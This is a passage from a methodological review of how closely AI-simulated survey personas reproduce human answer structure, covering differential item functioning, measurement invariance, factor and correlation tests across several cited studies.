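Matching people on a questionnaire score works only if the score is accurate. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017) explains, for a physics test, that DIF analysis allows the groups to differ in ability but assumes that the overall score measures ability accurately. Researchers therefore use anchor items, which they believe to be free of DIF, to put both groups on the same scale. If they don't know which items are free of DIF, they often start with the total score, remove the items that the DIF test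 flags, and repeat.

This procedure fails when most items are biased in the same direction. Suppose a scale has ten equally discriminating items. On eight of them, women's logits are 0.6 higher than those of men with the same trait level, and the other two are fair. The average bias is 0.48, so the scale makes women's trait level look 0.48 too high. After matching, the eight biased items show a gap of only 0.6 − 0.48 = 0.12, which is negligible under the guidelines above. The two fair items show a gap of −0.48, which counts as moderate. The researcher therefore flags the two fair items, and removing them makes the matching score more biased.

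Simulated samples are especially prone to this problem because one language model writes all the answers. If it gives female personas a slightly more progressive answer to everything, most items will be biased in the same direction. Ready-made trait scores don't help, since they may contain the same bias. *Detecting Differential Item Functioning across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty* does not use the ability estimates supplied with a language test because any DIF in them might have affected its analysis. The dissertation *New Statistical Methods for Analyzing Measurement Bias in Multi-Item Surveys* develops a model for yes-or-no items that handles several respondent characteristics at once and does not require the researcher to name anchors. But no DIF method can detect a bias that affects every item equally, for the same reason that the scalar test can't.

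### Adding the source of the answers

So far the regression compares women with men. To judge a simulation, researchers can pool human and simulated answers and add S, which is 0 for a human and 1 for a persona, along with its interaction with the group:

$$\operatorname{logit}P(Y\ge k)=\alpha_k+\beta\,\theta+\gamma\,G+\delta\,S+\omega\,GS$$

The coefficient γ is now the gap between women and men of equal trait level among humans, and δ is the difference between male personas and real men at that trait level. Among personas, the gap between women and men is γ + ω, so ω is the group difference that the model adds. We focus on ω because an accurate simulation reproduces any human DIF, just as it would reproduce unequal loadings. In that case ω is zero, even if the personas show DIF.

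Take an item on whether gun laws should be stricter. Among humans, women are 0.2 logits more likely to agree than equally conservative men. Among personas the gap is 1.0 logits, so ω is 0.8. If men at that level of conservatism have a 50% chance of agreeing in both sources, the probabilities are as follows:

| | Men | Women | Gap in logits | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50% | 55% | 0.2 | 5 |
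| Personas | 50% | 73% | 1.0 | 23 |

Under the guidelines above, the human gap is negligible and the simulated gap is large. The gap in percentage points depends on the share of men who agree. If 80% of the men agree, the same coefficients give 83% for real women and 92% for female personas, so the gaps are 3 and 12 points. Researchers should therefore report probabilities at several trait levels as well as the coefficient.

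A table of group averages could miss this error completely. Suppose that real women are on average 0.5 units less conservative than men, and that each unit of conservatism lowers the logit of agreement by 1.6. This difference in conservatism then accounts for 0.8 logits, and the DIF of 0.2 brings the gap between a typical woman and a typical man to 1.0. The gap would be the same if female and male personas were equally conservative but differed by 1.0 logits on this item. The model would then have replaced a difference in ideology with a difference tied to gender on one topic, which would mislead a researcher who wanted to know why women favour stricter gun laws.

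A scale score could miss it too if another item had an ω of −0.8, since the two would roughly cancel. In *Not Yet*, Wang, Zou and colleagues call for item-level comparisons of human and simulated personality data for this reason.

The equation above assumes that the trait has the same slope in both sources and both groups. Adding the products θG, θS and θGS removes that assumption, and θGS shows whether the gap that the model adds depends on the trait, as it would if only conservative female personas gave stereotyped answers. Estimating these terms takes a lot of data. Even the simpler ω has a standard error of roughly 0.19 with 500 respondents in each of the four cells and answers split fairly evenly. Simulating an unlimited number of personas would only reduce it to about 0.13, because the human sample stays the same size. Such a study would clearly detect an ω of 0.8 but not one of 0.2.

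A flagged item is not necessarily bad. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 school test items. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor subject areas that the tests covered on purpose. Similarly, an item about guns may measure both conservatism and experience with guns. This matters less for ω, because an accurate simulation should reproduce both influences.

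### The Korean Rasch benchmark

Song and Hong (2026) carried out a detailed item response study of demographic personas in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*. Their human data came from 6,245 Korean adults, who rated how well they could do seven tasks on a computer and seven on a mobile device without help. The four options ran from "not at all" to "very much". Song and Hong fitted a Rasch rating scale model, in which all items have the same discrimination:

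$$\ln\frac{P(Y=k)}{P(Y=k-1)}=\theta-d_j-\tau_k$$

Here d is the difficulty of item j, and τ is a threshold that all items on the scale share. They then held the human parameters fixed and used them to score the answers of 1,300 personas, whose age, education, region and sex matched the population. Each persona also included short narratives about work, family and cultural life. The model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has downloadable weights. Each request contained one persona, one item and an instruction not to guess from stereotypes.

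To compare the items, Song and Hong kept the human thresholds and re-estimated the difficulties from the simulated answers, with the average difficulty set to zero in both sources. The results for the computer tasks, in logits, were:

| Task | Humans | Personas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan for malware | 1.03 | 2.80 | 1.77 |
| Change browser settings | 0.48 | −0.07 | −0.55 |
| Write documents | 0.23 | −0.49 | −0.72 |
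| Install software | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Connect external devices | −0.38 | −0.27 | 0.11 |
| Connect to the internet | −0.50 | −1.25 | −0.75 |
| Send files | −0.83 | −0.84 | −0.01 |

The rank correlation between the two sets of difficulties is 0.79, but malware scanning is an outlier. It is 1.77 logits harder for personas, which means that a persona's odds of choosing one option over the option below it are about six times lower than those of a person with the same measured skill. On mobile devices, the rank correlation is 0.68 and malware scanning is again the outlier, at 1.73 logits harder. These figures depend on the choice of anchor. The differences have to sum to zero, so one very hard item makes the others look easier. Malware scanning is about 2.1 logits harder when measured against the other six computer tasks instead of all seven.

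For the same reason, the table cannot show an error that all the items share. The personas' average computer skill was 2.42 logits above the human average, which could reflect a real difference in simulated skill or a general reluctance to choose low answers. The second explanation has some support. Humans chose "not at all" for 21.5% of the computer items, and the personas for 0.18%. Song and Hong also gave some personas information about internet access and use. For the 25 described as not having used the internet in the past month, the model chose "not at all" for 17% of the computer items and "not really" for 75%. Real people who reported the same chose "not at all" in 78% of their answers.

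The personas' answers were also too predictable. Infit, a statistic that compares the answers' actual deviations from a statistical model's predictions with the expected deviations, should be close to 1. It was between 0.45 and 0.68 for 12 of the 14 items, compared with 0.80 to 1.27 for humans. The problem did not show in Cronbach's alpha, which was 0.94 for the personas on both scales and 0.97 and 0.94 for humans.

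Song and Hong did not run a DIF test. They call the shifts in difficulty descriptive and did not examine DIF across human groups. In the notation above, their results provide evidence about δ for each item but not about ω. For example, the published results don't show whether malware scanning is too hard for all the personas alike or mainly for older women. However, their data and code are public and every persona has a recorded sex, age and education, so other researchers could run the test.

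### Few studies test demographic personas, and fewer use attitude items

The closest published work is *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, presented at a conference in April 2026. The study prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude to answer the CES-D, a questionnaire on symptoms of depression, as demographically distinct personas. It then tested for DIF with an item response model for ordered answers. The simulated answers showed DIF by gender, but in a different pattern from human data, which suggests that ω was not zero for some items. However, the abstract gives no coefficients or sample sizes, and it attributes the DIF more to sampling variance than to item wording. The CES-D also measures symptoms, not opinions. There appears to be no published estimate of the source-by-group interaction for demographic personas on a scale of political or social attitudes.

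Most other item response studies of simulated respondents use school tests. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models can preserve much of the order of item difficulty, though how much varies widely between tests. They often get the level and spread wrong. In *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024), difficulties estimated from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correlated above 0.7 with human ones on algebra items, but the standard deviation of proficiency was between 0.29 and 0.58 for the models studied, compared with 0.98 for people. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) prompted models with personas on a vocabulary dataset. The match with human difficulties was 0.61 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.22 for the much smaller Mistral-7b, while GPT-3.5's answers varied too little to fit an item response model. *Can Large Language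 Models Emulate Human Performance on Educational Assessments?* found larger distortions with the newer GPT-5 than with GPT-4o on fourth-grade mathematics. Adding background information about the pupils helped only modestly.

Some studies include one part of the necessary design. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) gives simulated pupils 48 first names that vary by race and gender, but reports only aggregate results for these categories. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares each item's factor loading between humans and digital twins, including twins given only demographic information. One item's loading was 0.25 lower among humans than among these demographic-only twins, and another's was 0.09 higher. Unequal loadings correspond to non-uniform DIF, but the groups compared here are humans and twins, not demographic groups.

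Zeinfeld and colleagues ran formal DIF tests on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam, with humans as one group and six chatbots without personas as the other. Mantel-Haenszel flagged all ten chemistry items that logistic regression flagged, but in the opposite direction. This looks more like a reversed sign in one analysis than a real disagreement. As a placebo check, they replaced the chatbots with random samples of humans 50 times and counted the items that the tests still flagged. Logistic regression flagged none on the entrance exam, while Mantel-Haenszel flagged many items at least once. This check is worth copying in a persona study because it would supply a human baseline.

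Item response research on language models has used attitude items, but not in a DIF test with demographic personas. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) treats the models as respondents to political questions and mentions DIF between model families as a possible use. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) had personas at different positions on five political dimensions answer 1,224 items. The direction of their answers matched the sign of the human discrimination parameter for 91% to 100% of strongly loading items. A model can therefore usually identify which end of a question is conservative, but this is much easier than reproducing how strongly the item discriminates in each group.

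### Matching on a trait that the prompt determines

A DIF test also requires researchers to match personas on the trait, which is harder than matching people. A woman's conservatism depends on her upbringing, her friends and much else that no survey records, whereas a persona has only its prompt. If each item goes to the model in a separate call, the attributes listed in the prompt determine the expected answer to every item and therefore the trait level.

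Suppose the model makes female personas much less conservative than male personas of the same party. Among personas with the same moderately conservative score, the women will then mostly be Republicans, while the men will include more Democrats. If party affects answers about guns beyond its effect on conservatism, the researcher will mistake a party effect for DIF by gender. Adding party to the regression reduces this problem, but once the regression contains every attribute in the prompt, the trait is a combination of variables already in it. The estimates of γ and ω then depend on the assumed shape of the relationship or on random noise in the score.

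Some people may also have no persona with a matching score. In the Korean study, 14% of people chose the lowest option for every computer item, but no persona did. Zeinfeld and colleagues dealt with a similar gap by removing the students whose scores fell outside the chatbots' range. That makes the comparison fairer, but in a persona study it would exclude the people whom the model fails to simulate.

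Each persona usually copies one person's attributes, so a researcher could match on that real respondent's trait score instead, but this would penalise even a perfect model. The prompt contains the woman's sex and party but not her conservatism score, so the model should answer as a randomly chosen woman from her party would. Female personas will then, correctly, be less conservative on average than male ones. If the researcher matches them on scores that were not in the prompt, that average difference appears as excess DIF. In the gun example, women's lower conservatism was worth 0.8 logits, so this mistake alone could produce much of an ω of 0.8.

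Putting the whole questionnaire into one conversation is better, because two personas with identical attributes can then develop different trait levels, and researchers can match each on its own rest score. Researchers can also make the trait an input. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, train small additions to a language model that feed it five personality scores drawn from the distribution of human scores. If they added sex as an input, they could simulate women and men with exactly the same scores and compare their answers item by item. Their current system takes no demographic inputs, so researchers cannot yet use it to test for DIF between groups.

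## Invariance and factor-structure tests on psychological questionnaires

Most researchers who test the structure of simulated answers use personality inventories or workplace scales rather than political questions. Decades of human data show which items on these questionnaires correlate, so researchers know what structure to look for. Their findings seem to conflict, with some reporting that language models reproduce a questionnaire's factors and others finding no usable factors.

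### Early tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found no personality model that fitted their simulated answers. The language models also often agreed with opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted. Questionnaires include these reverse-keyed items because someone who agrees with one should disagree with the other, so a respondent who agrees with both is reacting to something other than the trait.

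*Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024) compares two kinds of persona. The generic personas were 150 random descriptions of four or five sentences each. The specific personas described 1,000 participants in a large British personality survey, mostly by demographic details such as age, sex, ethnicity, education, occupation and income. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the Big Five Inventory (a questionnaire on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and several related scales.

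The generic personas gave more internally consistent answers than the demographic personas. With the generic personas, Cronbach's alpha reached the customary 0.70 on all 13 subscales for GPT-4 and on 11 for GPT-3.5. With the demographic personas, it reached 0.70 on only four subscales for GPT-4 and three for GPT-3.5, and some values lay between 0.10 and 0.50. The factor analysis of GPT-4's demographic personas could not run because the covariance matrix had a negative eigenvalue.

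The procedure helps explain this result. Petrov and colleagues sent each item in a separate call at a temperature of zero, so answers to different items correlated mainly where the persona text shifted them together. A sentence about loving parties shifts the answers to the extraversion items together, but an income bracket mostly doesn't.

### Two existing scales and two new ones

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* reports the most direct invariance tests of demographic personas. Each of its four preregistered studies compared about 300 people from the United Kingdom with about 300 personas simulated by GPT-4o-mini. The prompts gave age and gender, plus ethnicity in three of the studies. The model received the whole questionnaire at once, and the researchers averaged its answers over three wordings of the prompt.

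The first two studies used existing scales, one on noticing climate change in everyday life and one on confidence with computers and communication technology. For the other two, the researchers drafted items about shame and guilt over using AI and about anxiety over AI. They ran exploratory factor analysis on the simulated answers to find groups of correlated items without fixing the groups in advance. They used the results to shorten the drafts into brief scales before surveying people.

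The comparative fit index (CFI) for people against personas was as follows at each step:

| Scale | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change perception | 0.894 | 0.853 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
| Technology confidence | 0.953 | 0.937 | 0.906 | 0.819 |
| AI shame and guilt (new) | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.961 | 0.000 |
| AI anxiety (new) | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.390 |

The simulated data had the intended factors in three of the four studies. The abstract is generous in describing configural and metric invariance as consistent, because the climate scale failed the configural step and the technology scale's fit fell by 0.016 at the metric step, more than the 0.01 the researchers allowed. They call this partial support. Only the two new scales reached scalar invariance, and the researchers accept it as approximate for the shame and guilt scale, whose fit fell by 0.011.

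The researchers suggest that the new scales did better because language models read items in a standardized way, with less noise from the circumstances of a particular study, so factors found in simulated data may generalize well. A simpler explanation is that the researchers used the same simulated answers to select the items and then as one of the two groups in the invariance test. The human data were new, though, and the factor models fitted them reasonably well, with CFIs of 0.963 and 0.943. So GPT-4o-mini can help researchers draft a scale on which people's answers fit the intended factors, but this does not show that it can reproduce answers to an existing scale.

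The abstract also reports that correlation tests showed substantial differences between real and simulated data. These tests correlated the scores of simulated people with those of real people who had similar demographics, rather than comparing correlations between items. In three studies, the correlation was close to zero. The researchers later judged the hypothesis behind these tests poorly specified, because a high correlation would require age, gender and ethnicity to largely determine the scores.

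In the technology study, which matched each persona to a real person's age and gender, correlations between simulated and real scores on the same subscale ranged from 0.20 to 0.34. All six simulated scores correlated most strongly with real problem-solving. The simulated communication score, for example, correlated at 0.35 with real problem-solving and 0.30 with real communication. Age and gender apparently carried some information about a person's general confidence with technology, but very little about any particular skill.

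### Personality networks of digital twins

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* tests whether more information about each person solves the problem. Four language models answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory as each of about 2,000 Americans in a dataset. Each prompt contained one of seven sets of information about the person, from demographics alone to a rich set of their other survey answers.

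They estimated a network instead of a factor model. Each item is a node, and the link between two items is their correlation after accounting for the other items. An algorithm then sorts the items into communities. Configural invariance means that people and twins have the same communities, and metric invariance means that each item's links to the rest of its community are equally strong in both groups.

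The researchers chose networks because they expected the twins' compressed answers to make scalar and residual invariance fail almost automatically. This is only partly right. Suppose a model compresses each answer y to an item by

$$y'=m+c\,(y-m)$$

with c below 1. If m is the item's own human average, the trait's variance and the error variances shrink but the loadings and intercepts can stay the same. Scalar invariance then holds and residual invariance fails, much as it did for the two new scales about AI. If m is instead the midpoint of a five-point scale, each intercept ν shifts by (1 − c)(3 − ν). With c = 0.5, an intercept of 4.2 falls by 0.6 while one of 2.8 rises by 0.1, and scalar invariance generally fails. The network test avoids this difficulty only because it ignores item means altogether, so it can't detect a statement that every twin endorses too readily.

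Google's Gemma 4 reproduced the expected five communities with all seven sets of information. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did so with four of the sets, DeepSeek V4-Flash with three and Qwen 3.5 Plus with one. Most of the other comparisons reached configural invariance only after the researchers removed items that were unstable or in the wrong community. No comparison between people and twins reached metric invariance. Loadings differed significantly for more than half of the items and were often stronger among the twins.

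The results were slightly different for a second inventory, the 60-item NEO-FFI, with 702 people. Fewer than half of the loadings differed, but the human answers did not separate cleanly into five traits, so a simulation that perfectly reproduced the textbook structure would not have matched these people.

Richer information improved predictions of people's answers. Survey answers related to the Big Five worked nearly as well as the full set, and demographics alone did much worse. But the extra information did not produce metric invariance on either inventory. Most models also sorted the items into much the same five groups whatever information they received about the person, which suggests that much of the structure comes from the model's general knowledge of personality.

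### The Lithuanian audit of 37 models

*Plausible but Not Valid* covers far more models and more kinds of error. Its human data come from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 items in spring 2020. The items form 12 subscales that measure work performance, work engagement, attitudes toward organisational change and engagement with that change. The researchers gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, which included gender, age, education, managerial role, sector and length of employment. Each model answered all 68 items in a single call.

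A composite score from 0 to 1 combines the similarity of the item distributions, the pattern of item correlations, reliability, one mediation effect and demographic differences. The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81. The real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.89 against the full sample. A Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces the items' distributions and correlations without a language model, scored 0.82 when the researchers fitted it only to the other 163 employees.

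The composite hides large differences between real and simulated respondents. The typical person's answers had a standard deviation of 1.19 scale points across the items, compared with 0.79 for the simulated respondents, whose answers clustered near the middle of the scale. A simple classifier could tell every model's respondents from real ones almost perfectly, with a median AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

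Simulated answers were also too coherent. Cronbach's alpha exceeded the human value in 79% of model-subscale combinations. Under a standard criterion for whether two subscales measure different things, 33% of subscale pairs were too similar in the employees' answers, compared with 67% in the average simulated sample.

The audit compared factor loadings with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of loadings are proportional. To find out how much congruence arises by chance, the researchers shuffled the item labels 500 times:

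| Questionnaire | Mean congruence | Mean after shuffling | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes toward change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |

Seven models had no usable factor solution for work performance. Average congruence is highest for work engagement, but shuffled items score nearly as high. This can happen when most items load on the factors with similar strength, because swapping items then changes little. Work performance is the only one of the four questionnaires with strong evidence. The researchers also tried the CFI test for invariance but left it out of the scoring because the factor models did not converge reliably. The audit therefore measures similarity of structure and does not establish whether loadings or intercepts are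 equal.

Excess coherence can create effects that don't exist. The original survey found that employees with better attitudes toward change were more engaged, and that engaged employees rated their performance higher. The indirect effect of attitudes on performance through engagement was about 0.16 among the employees (0.42 × 0.39) and 0.42 in the median model. Of seven other indirect paths that were not significant among the employees, four were significant in the pooled simulated data.

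If three variables all correlate at r, the standardized indirect effect is r²/(1 + r), whatever they measure. With r = 0.2 this is 0.03, which could easily go undetected in a survey of a few hundred people. With r = 0.5 it is 0.17. If a model's favourable opinions all correlate with one another, researchers will therefore find mediation almost anywhere they test for it.

The models did better when the researchers changed only one detail of a profile. Besides the job-role result described earlier, switching between higher and secondary education moved the answers by 0.33 human standard deviations on average. The difference among the employees was 0.44, but only 15 of them had secondary education. Switching gender moved the answers by 0.06, and the human answers did not differ significantly by gender. So on average these models did not exaggerate group differences, even though their answers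 to different items were too strongly correlated.

### The October 2026 follow-up

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, repeated the audit with 47 text-generating models and 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each answer option instead of text. They also reported the average correlation between two items, which was 0.22 among the employees and 0.36 for the median text-generating model. The largest component accounted for 28% of the variance in the human answers and 49% in the simulated ones.

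The composite score had not reflected this because its correlation component compares only the pattern of correlations. A simulated sample would still get the maximum score on that component if every correlation were 1.6 times too large.

Decision models failed in another way. Their correlations were closer to the human level, with a median of 0.28, but nearly all the items moved together. Among the employees, the average correlation between items was 0.16 higher within a subscale than between subscales. The margin was smaller in 13 of the 14 decision models, and only 0.02 in two. A model's probabilities for one item also appear to depend little on the other items in the request. When the researchers sent one model its questions in three batches instead of together, 98% of its rounded answers stayed the same.

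They also tested how well a profile predicts a person's answers. A regression on the same profile details, fitted to 163 employees, predicted other employees' answers only 1.0% better than the overall answer frequencies did. Most of what makes one person's answers correlate with each other is therefore missing from the profile. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that a simulated respondent can reproduce the correlations only by inventing personal differences, and that text-generating models do this too much.

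The follow-up weakens one reading of the original audit. When the researchers scored every sample against the 100 profiled employees alone, a second group of 100 real employees averaged 0.79. Eight text-generating models scored higher, up to 0.84. A sample of 100 is too small for the composite to rank the best models against real people. The mediation part, which put MiniMax M3 in first place, is especially noisy. The excess correlation is better evidence because it appears in 42 of the 47 text-generating models.

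In the original audit, the latest release scored lower than its predecessor in eight of ten product lines, and in five of these the drop was larger than the noise. Models handle reverse-keyed items better than they used to, but problems remain. In the original audit, these items correlated negatively with the others, as they should, in all 31 models checked. But Microsoft's decision model gave "I usually resist new ideas" an average of 3.86 out of 5, while the employees averaged 1.86.

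### Correlations between personality traits

A model might portray each trait well but get the relations between traits wrong. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (Feng, Fang and Evans, 2026) tested this with the HEXACO inventory, which adds honesty-humility to five traits similar to the Big Five. Each persona prompt gave no demographics and, for each trait, described the person as high or low or left the trait out. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3.2 then answered 100 items.

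When the prompt named a trait, all three models shifted it in the right direction. The researchers then compared each model's 15 correlations among the six traits with those of 500 people from five countries and regions. As a baseline, they compared two groups of 100 people, whose sets of correlations correlated at 0.558. The models' correlation with the human set was 0.432 for DeepSeek and 0.056 for Llama. GPT-4o-mini gave 69% of the correlations the right sign, close to the 72% agreement between the human groups.

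These figures are hard to interpret because the prompts set each trait independently, while traits in real people are correlated. Feng and colleagues note this problem, so they also measured how far the other five traits moved for each standard deviation of change in the named one. When a prompt asked for a low level of a trait, these side effects broadly matched the correlations between traits in people, with a cosine similarity of about 0.55 for all three models. When it asked for a high level, the similarity fell to about zero for Llama and below zero for the other two. A persona described as very conscientious, for example, may also shift on other traits in ways that are not typical of conscientious people.

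### Why the results disagree

The sharpest contradiction is between Petrov and colleagues, whose demographic personas often gave answers too incoherent to form a scale, and the Lithuanian audit, whose simulated employees gave answers that were too coherent. Much of this difference probably arose because Petrov and colleagues asked the questions in separate calls, while the audit used a single call. The models were also two or more years of development apart, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of calls. When the audit split the questionnaire into 12 calls, some models' average scores changed considerably, but the researchers did not repeat the factor analysis on those answers.

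Adding detail to a persona matters mainly when the detail relates to the trait being measured. Petrov and colleagues got better scales from four sentences about someone's habits than from a dozen demographic facts, and related survey answers helped the digital twins more than a long profile did.

Some positive results come from comparing simulated people with each other. In the in-silico study, the two new scales passed every invariance step between simulated men and women, including the residual step, which all four scales failed when personas were compared with real people. The abstract reports full invariance across gender, although the climate scale's CFI fell from 0.827 to 0.640 by the scalar step. The researchers did not run the same test on real men and women.

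Item wording probably helps too. The work performance questionnaire covers doing one's tasks, contributing beyond them and behaving counterproductively, and a careful reader could sort its items into these three groups without any data. The questionnaire on attitudes toward change separates thoughts, feelings and intended behaviour about the same subject, which are harder to tell apart, and fewer than half of the models did better than chance on it. But the climate scale doesn't fit this explanation, because GPT-4o-mini failed to reproduce its subscales even though they cover distinct topics (feelings, temperature, water and the media). The researchers suspect that the scale's five-point answer format or disinformation about climate change in the training data caused the failure, but they tested neither.

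A fit index measures how closely answers match a theoretical model, so a higher value does not mean they are more like people's answers. The three-factor model of AI shame and guilt had a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.963 among real respondents and at least 0.993 among simulated men and women. Answers generated directly from the three-factor model would score nearly 1, but they would resemble real people's answers less than the simulated respondents' answers do.

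Fit indices can also indicate good fit when answers have hardly any structure. GPT-3.5's demographic personas had an RMSEA of 0.06, the same as the human sample, although most of their loadings were below 0.50. Two items with loadings of 0.3 on the same factor should correlate at only 0.09, so even a badly wrong factor model can't predict correlations far from the observed ones. Petrov and colleagues recognised this as the "reliability paradox". Another index, which compares the factor model with one in which all items are unrelated, was lower for the personas (0.57) than for people (0.75).

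### What these scales can show about social attitudes

Psychologists choose the items of a personality or work scale partly because people answer them consistently, but opinions on different political issues haven't been selected this way. Among the Lithuanian employees, the scale of attitudes toward change already had an alpha of 0.92, which leaves little room for a model to overstate that consistency. The average association between domestic issues was 0.23 among Converse's voters, so a model that makes answers too consistent could distort their opinions far more.

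Demographic prompts may also work better for politics than for personality. Party and religion are closely tied to how people vote, and people often write about those ties, while age and income are weak predictors of whether someone is anxious or organised. Petrov and colleagues give a similar reason for why GPT-3 did well on votes and their own personas did badly on traits. Poor results on personality scales are therefore weak evidence that a model will reproduce partisans' attitudes poorly.

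Compressed answers and trouble with negated statements are more likely to carry over, because they concern how a model uses an answer scale and reads a sentence, whatever the topic.

None of these studies tested invariance between real and simulated members of the same demographic group, which a researcher studying opinion within a party would need. The Lithuanian audit came closest by recomputing its composite score separately by gender, age and education. The median gap between groups was about 0.05 and the largest was 0.12, but the men's score was based on only 23 people. The climate scale is the questionnaire nearest to a contested public issue, and it was the only one of the four scales in its study that failed the configural step. However, one scale tested with one small model is too little to settle how models handle political opinions.

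## Correlations between attitudes in simulated and real populations

General social surveys cover topics as varied as abortion, taxes, religion and policing, and their questions are not meant to measure a single trait. Researchers comparing simulated and real answers therefore tend to use the correlation matrix, which shows how strongly the answers to each pair of questions correlate, instead of the factor model.

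### Constraint in 28 models

Barrie and Cerina's *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (2026) is the broadest comparison of this kind. They had 28 language models answer 52 attitude items from the 2024 General Social Survey as demographic personas, then estimated polychoric correlations between the items for both the personas and the real respondents. They summarized each set of 1,326 correlations with two measures of constraint, Converse's term for how well one attitude predicts the others.

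One measure is the share of the variance captured by the first principal component, the weighted sum of the items that captures as much of their combined variance as possible. In American data, this component usually runs from liberal to conservative. If every pair of p items correlates at r, the component's share is r + (1 − r)/p. With 52 items, the share is 2% when the answers are unrelated and about 22% when every pair correlates at 0.2.

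The other measure, effective dependence, uses the determinant of the correlation matrix R. Statisticians usually define it as

$$D=1-|R|^{1/p}$$

The determinant is the product of the shares of variance left unexplained when each item is regressed on the ones before it (the second on the first, the third on the first two, and so on). Its p-th root is a kind of average of these shares. D is 0 if no item helps to predict any other and approaches 1 if some items are almost fully predictable from the rest.

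The two measures can disagree, as two sets of four items show:

| Correlations among four items | First component's share | Effective dependence |
|---|---|---|
| All six pairs at 0.2 | 40% | 0.05 |
| Two separate pairs at 0.6, the rest at 0 | 40% | 0.20 |

The first component's share can't tell one weak general tendency from two tight clusters, but effective dependence can.

Barrie and Cerina found substantially more constraint among the personas than among the real respondents. They accounted for uncertainty in the human figures by resampling the respondents many times and filling in missing answers in several plausible ways. Some answers are missing because General Social Survey respondents don't all get every question.

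They also held the persona traits fixed, so that only correlations among people with the same traits remained. This reduced constraint far more for the language models than for people. In terms of the law of total covariance, too much of the simulated covariance lies between demographic groups and too little within them. Any study that asks each question in a separate call will get this result almost automatically, because the answers share only the persona.

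Finally, they took the principal components of the human answers and measured how the simulated answers varied along each. The simulated answers varied too much along the leading dimension, and the secondary dimensions were missing. A secondary dimension might separate people who want more welfare spending and oppose abortion from people who hold the reverse combination, and a simulated public without that dimension has too few people in either group.

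The Lithuanian follow-up by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gives an idea of how large the excess might be, although it covers attitudes to work. The largest component's share was 49% in the median simulated sample, compared with 33% among the 100 employees whose profiles the language models received and 28% among all 263 employees. The 33% is the fairer human baseline because the largest component always reflects some chance correlation, and reflects more of it in a small sample.

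### Correlations between group averages

Researchers can also judge a simulation by whether it gets the relations between group averages right. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. It compares two ways of making Phi-3 Mini, a small language model, answer as a member of a group. The first is a short persona prompt, and the second is OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 with a separate add-on for each group, trained on Reddit forums where members of that group answer questions.

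OpinionGPT matched the human marginal distributions better than persona prompting did in eight of the ten groups. It improved on the unprompted model in all ten, and persona prompting did so in nine. The personas' answers varied far too little. OpinionGPT's answers often varied too much, which overstates disagreement within a group.

Williams and colleagues had sampled 500 answers to each question independently, so there were no simulated individuals whose answers they could correlate. Instead they computed each group's mean answer to each question and correlated the questions across the ten groups. They then compared the simulated matrix with the human one, both by correlating the entries, which tests the pattern, and by the root mean square error (RMSE), which also tests the size. They repeated this after averaging the questions into 12 topics:

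| | Pattern, questions | Error, questions | Pattern, topics | Error, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Human means, shuffled | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

Neither method comes close to the human baseline in the last row. Williams and colleagues emphasise that the ranking reverses on structure, with persona prompting ahead, but this result is less certain. For individual questions, persona prompting matches the pattern better but has the larger error. It does better on both measures only for topics. The narrow confidence intervals account for randomness in the models' answers but not for the choice of ten groups, some of which overlap.

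Correlating ten group means also gives different results from correlating the answers of thousands of people. Correlations between shuffled columns of ten numbers vary randomly around zero, with a standard deviation of one third. An error of 0.849 for the shuffled means therefore implies that the human correlations were typically about 0.78 in absolute value, far higher than opinions usually correlate among individuals. The group correlations are higher because averaging removes individual variation and because a few large contrasts, probably those between world regions, affect the answers to many questions.

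The score doesn't measure covariance within groups. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, proved that shuffling the answers to each question among a group's members leaves the score unchanged, because it doesn't change the group's means. They also built a generator that uses no language model and draws each answer independently from the group's human distribution. It scored 0.994 on the World Values Survey, where two halves of the human sample scored 0.995. The score works as it should for differences between groups, so they are right not to call this a defect.

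### Respondents within a group

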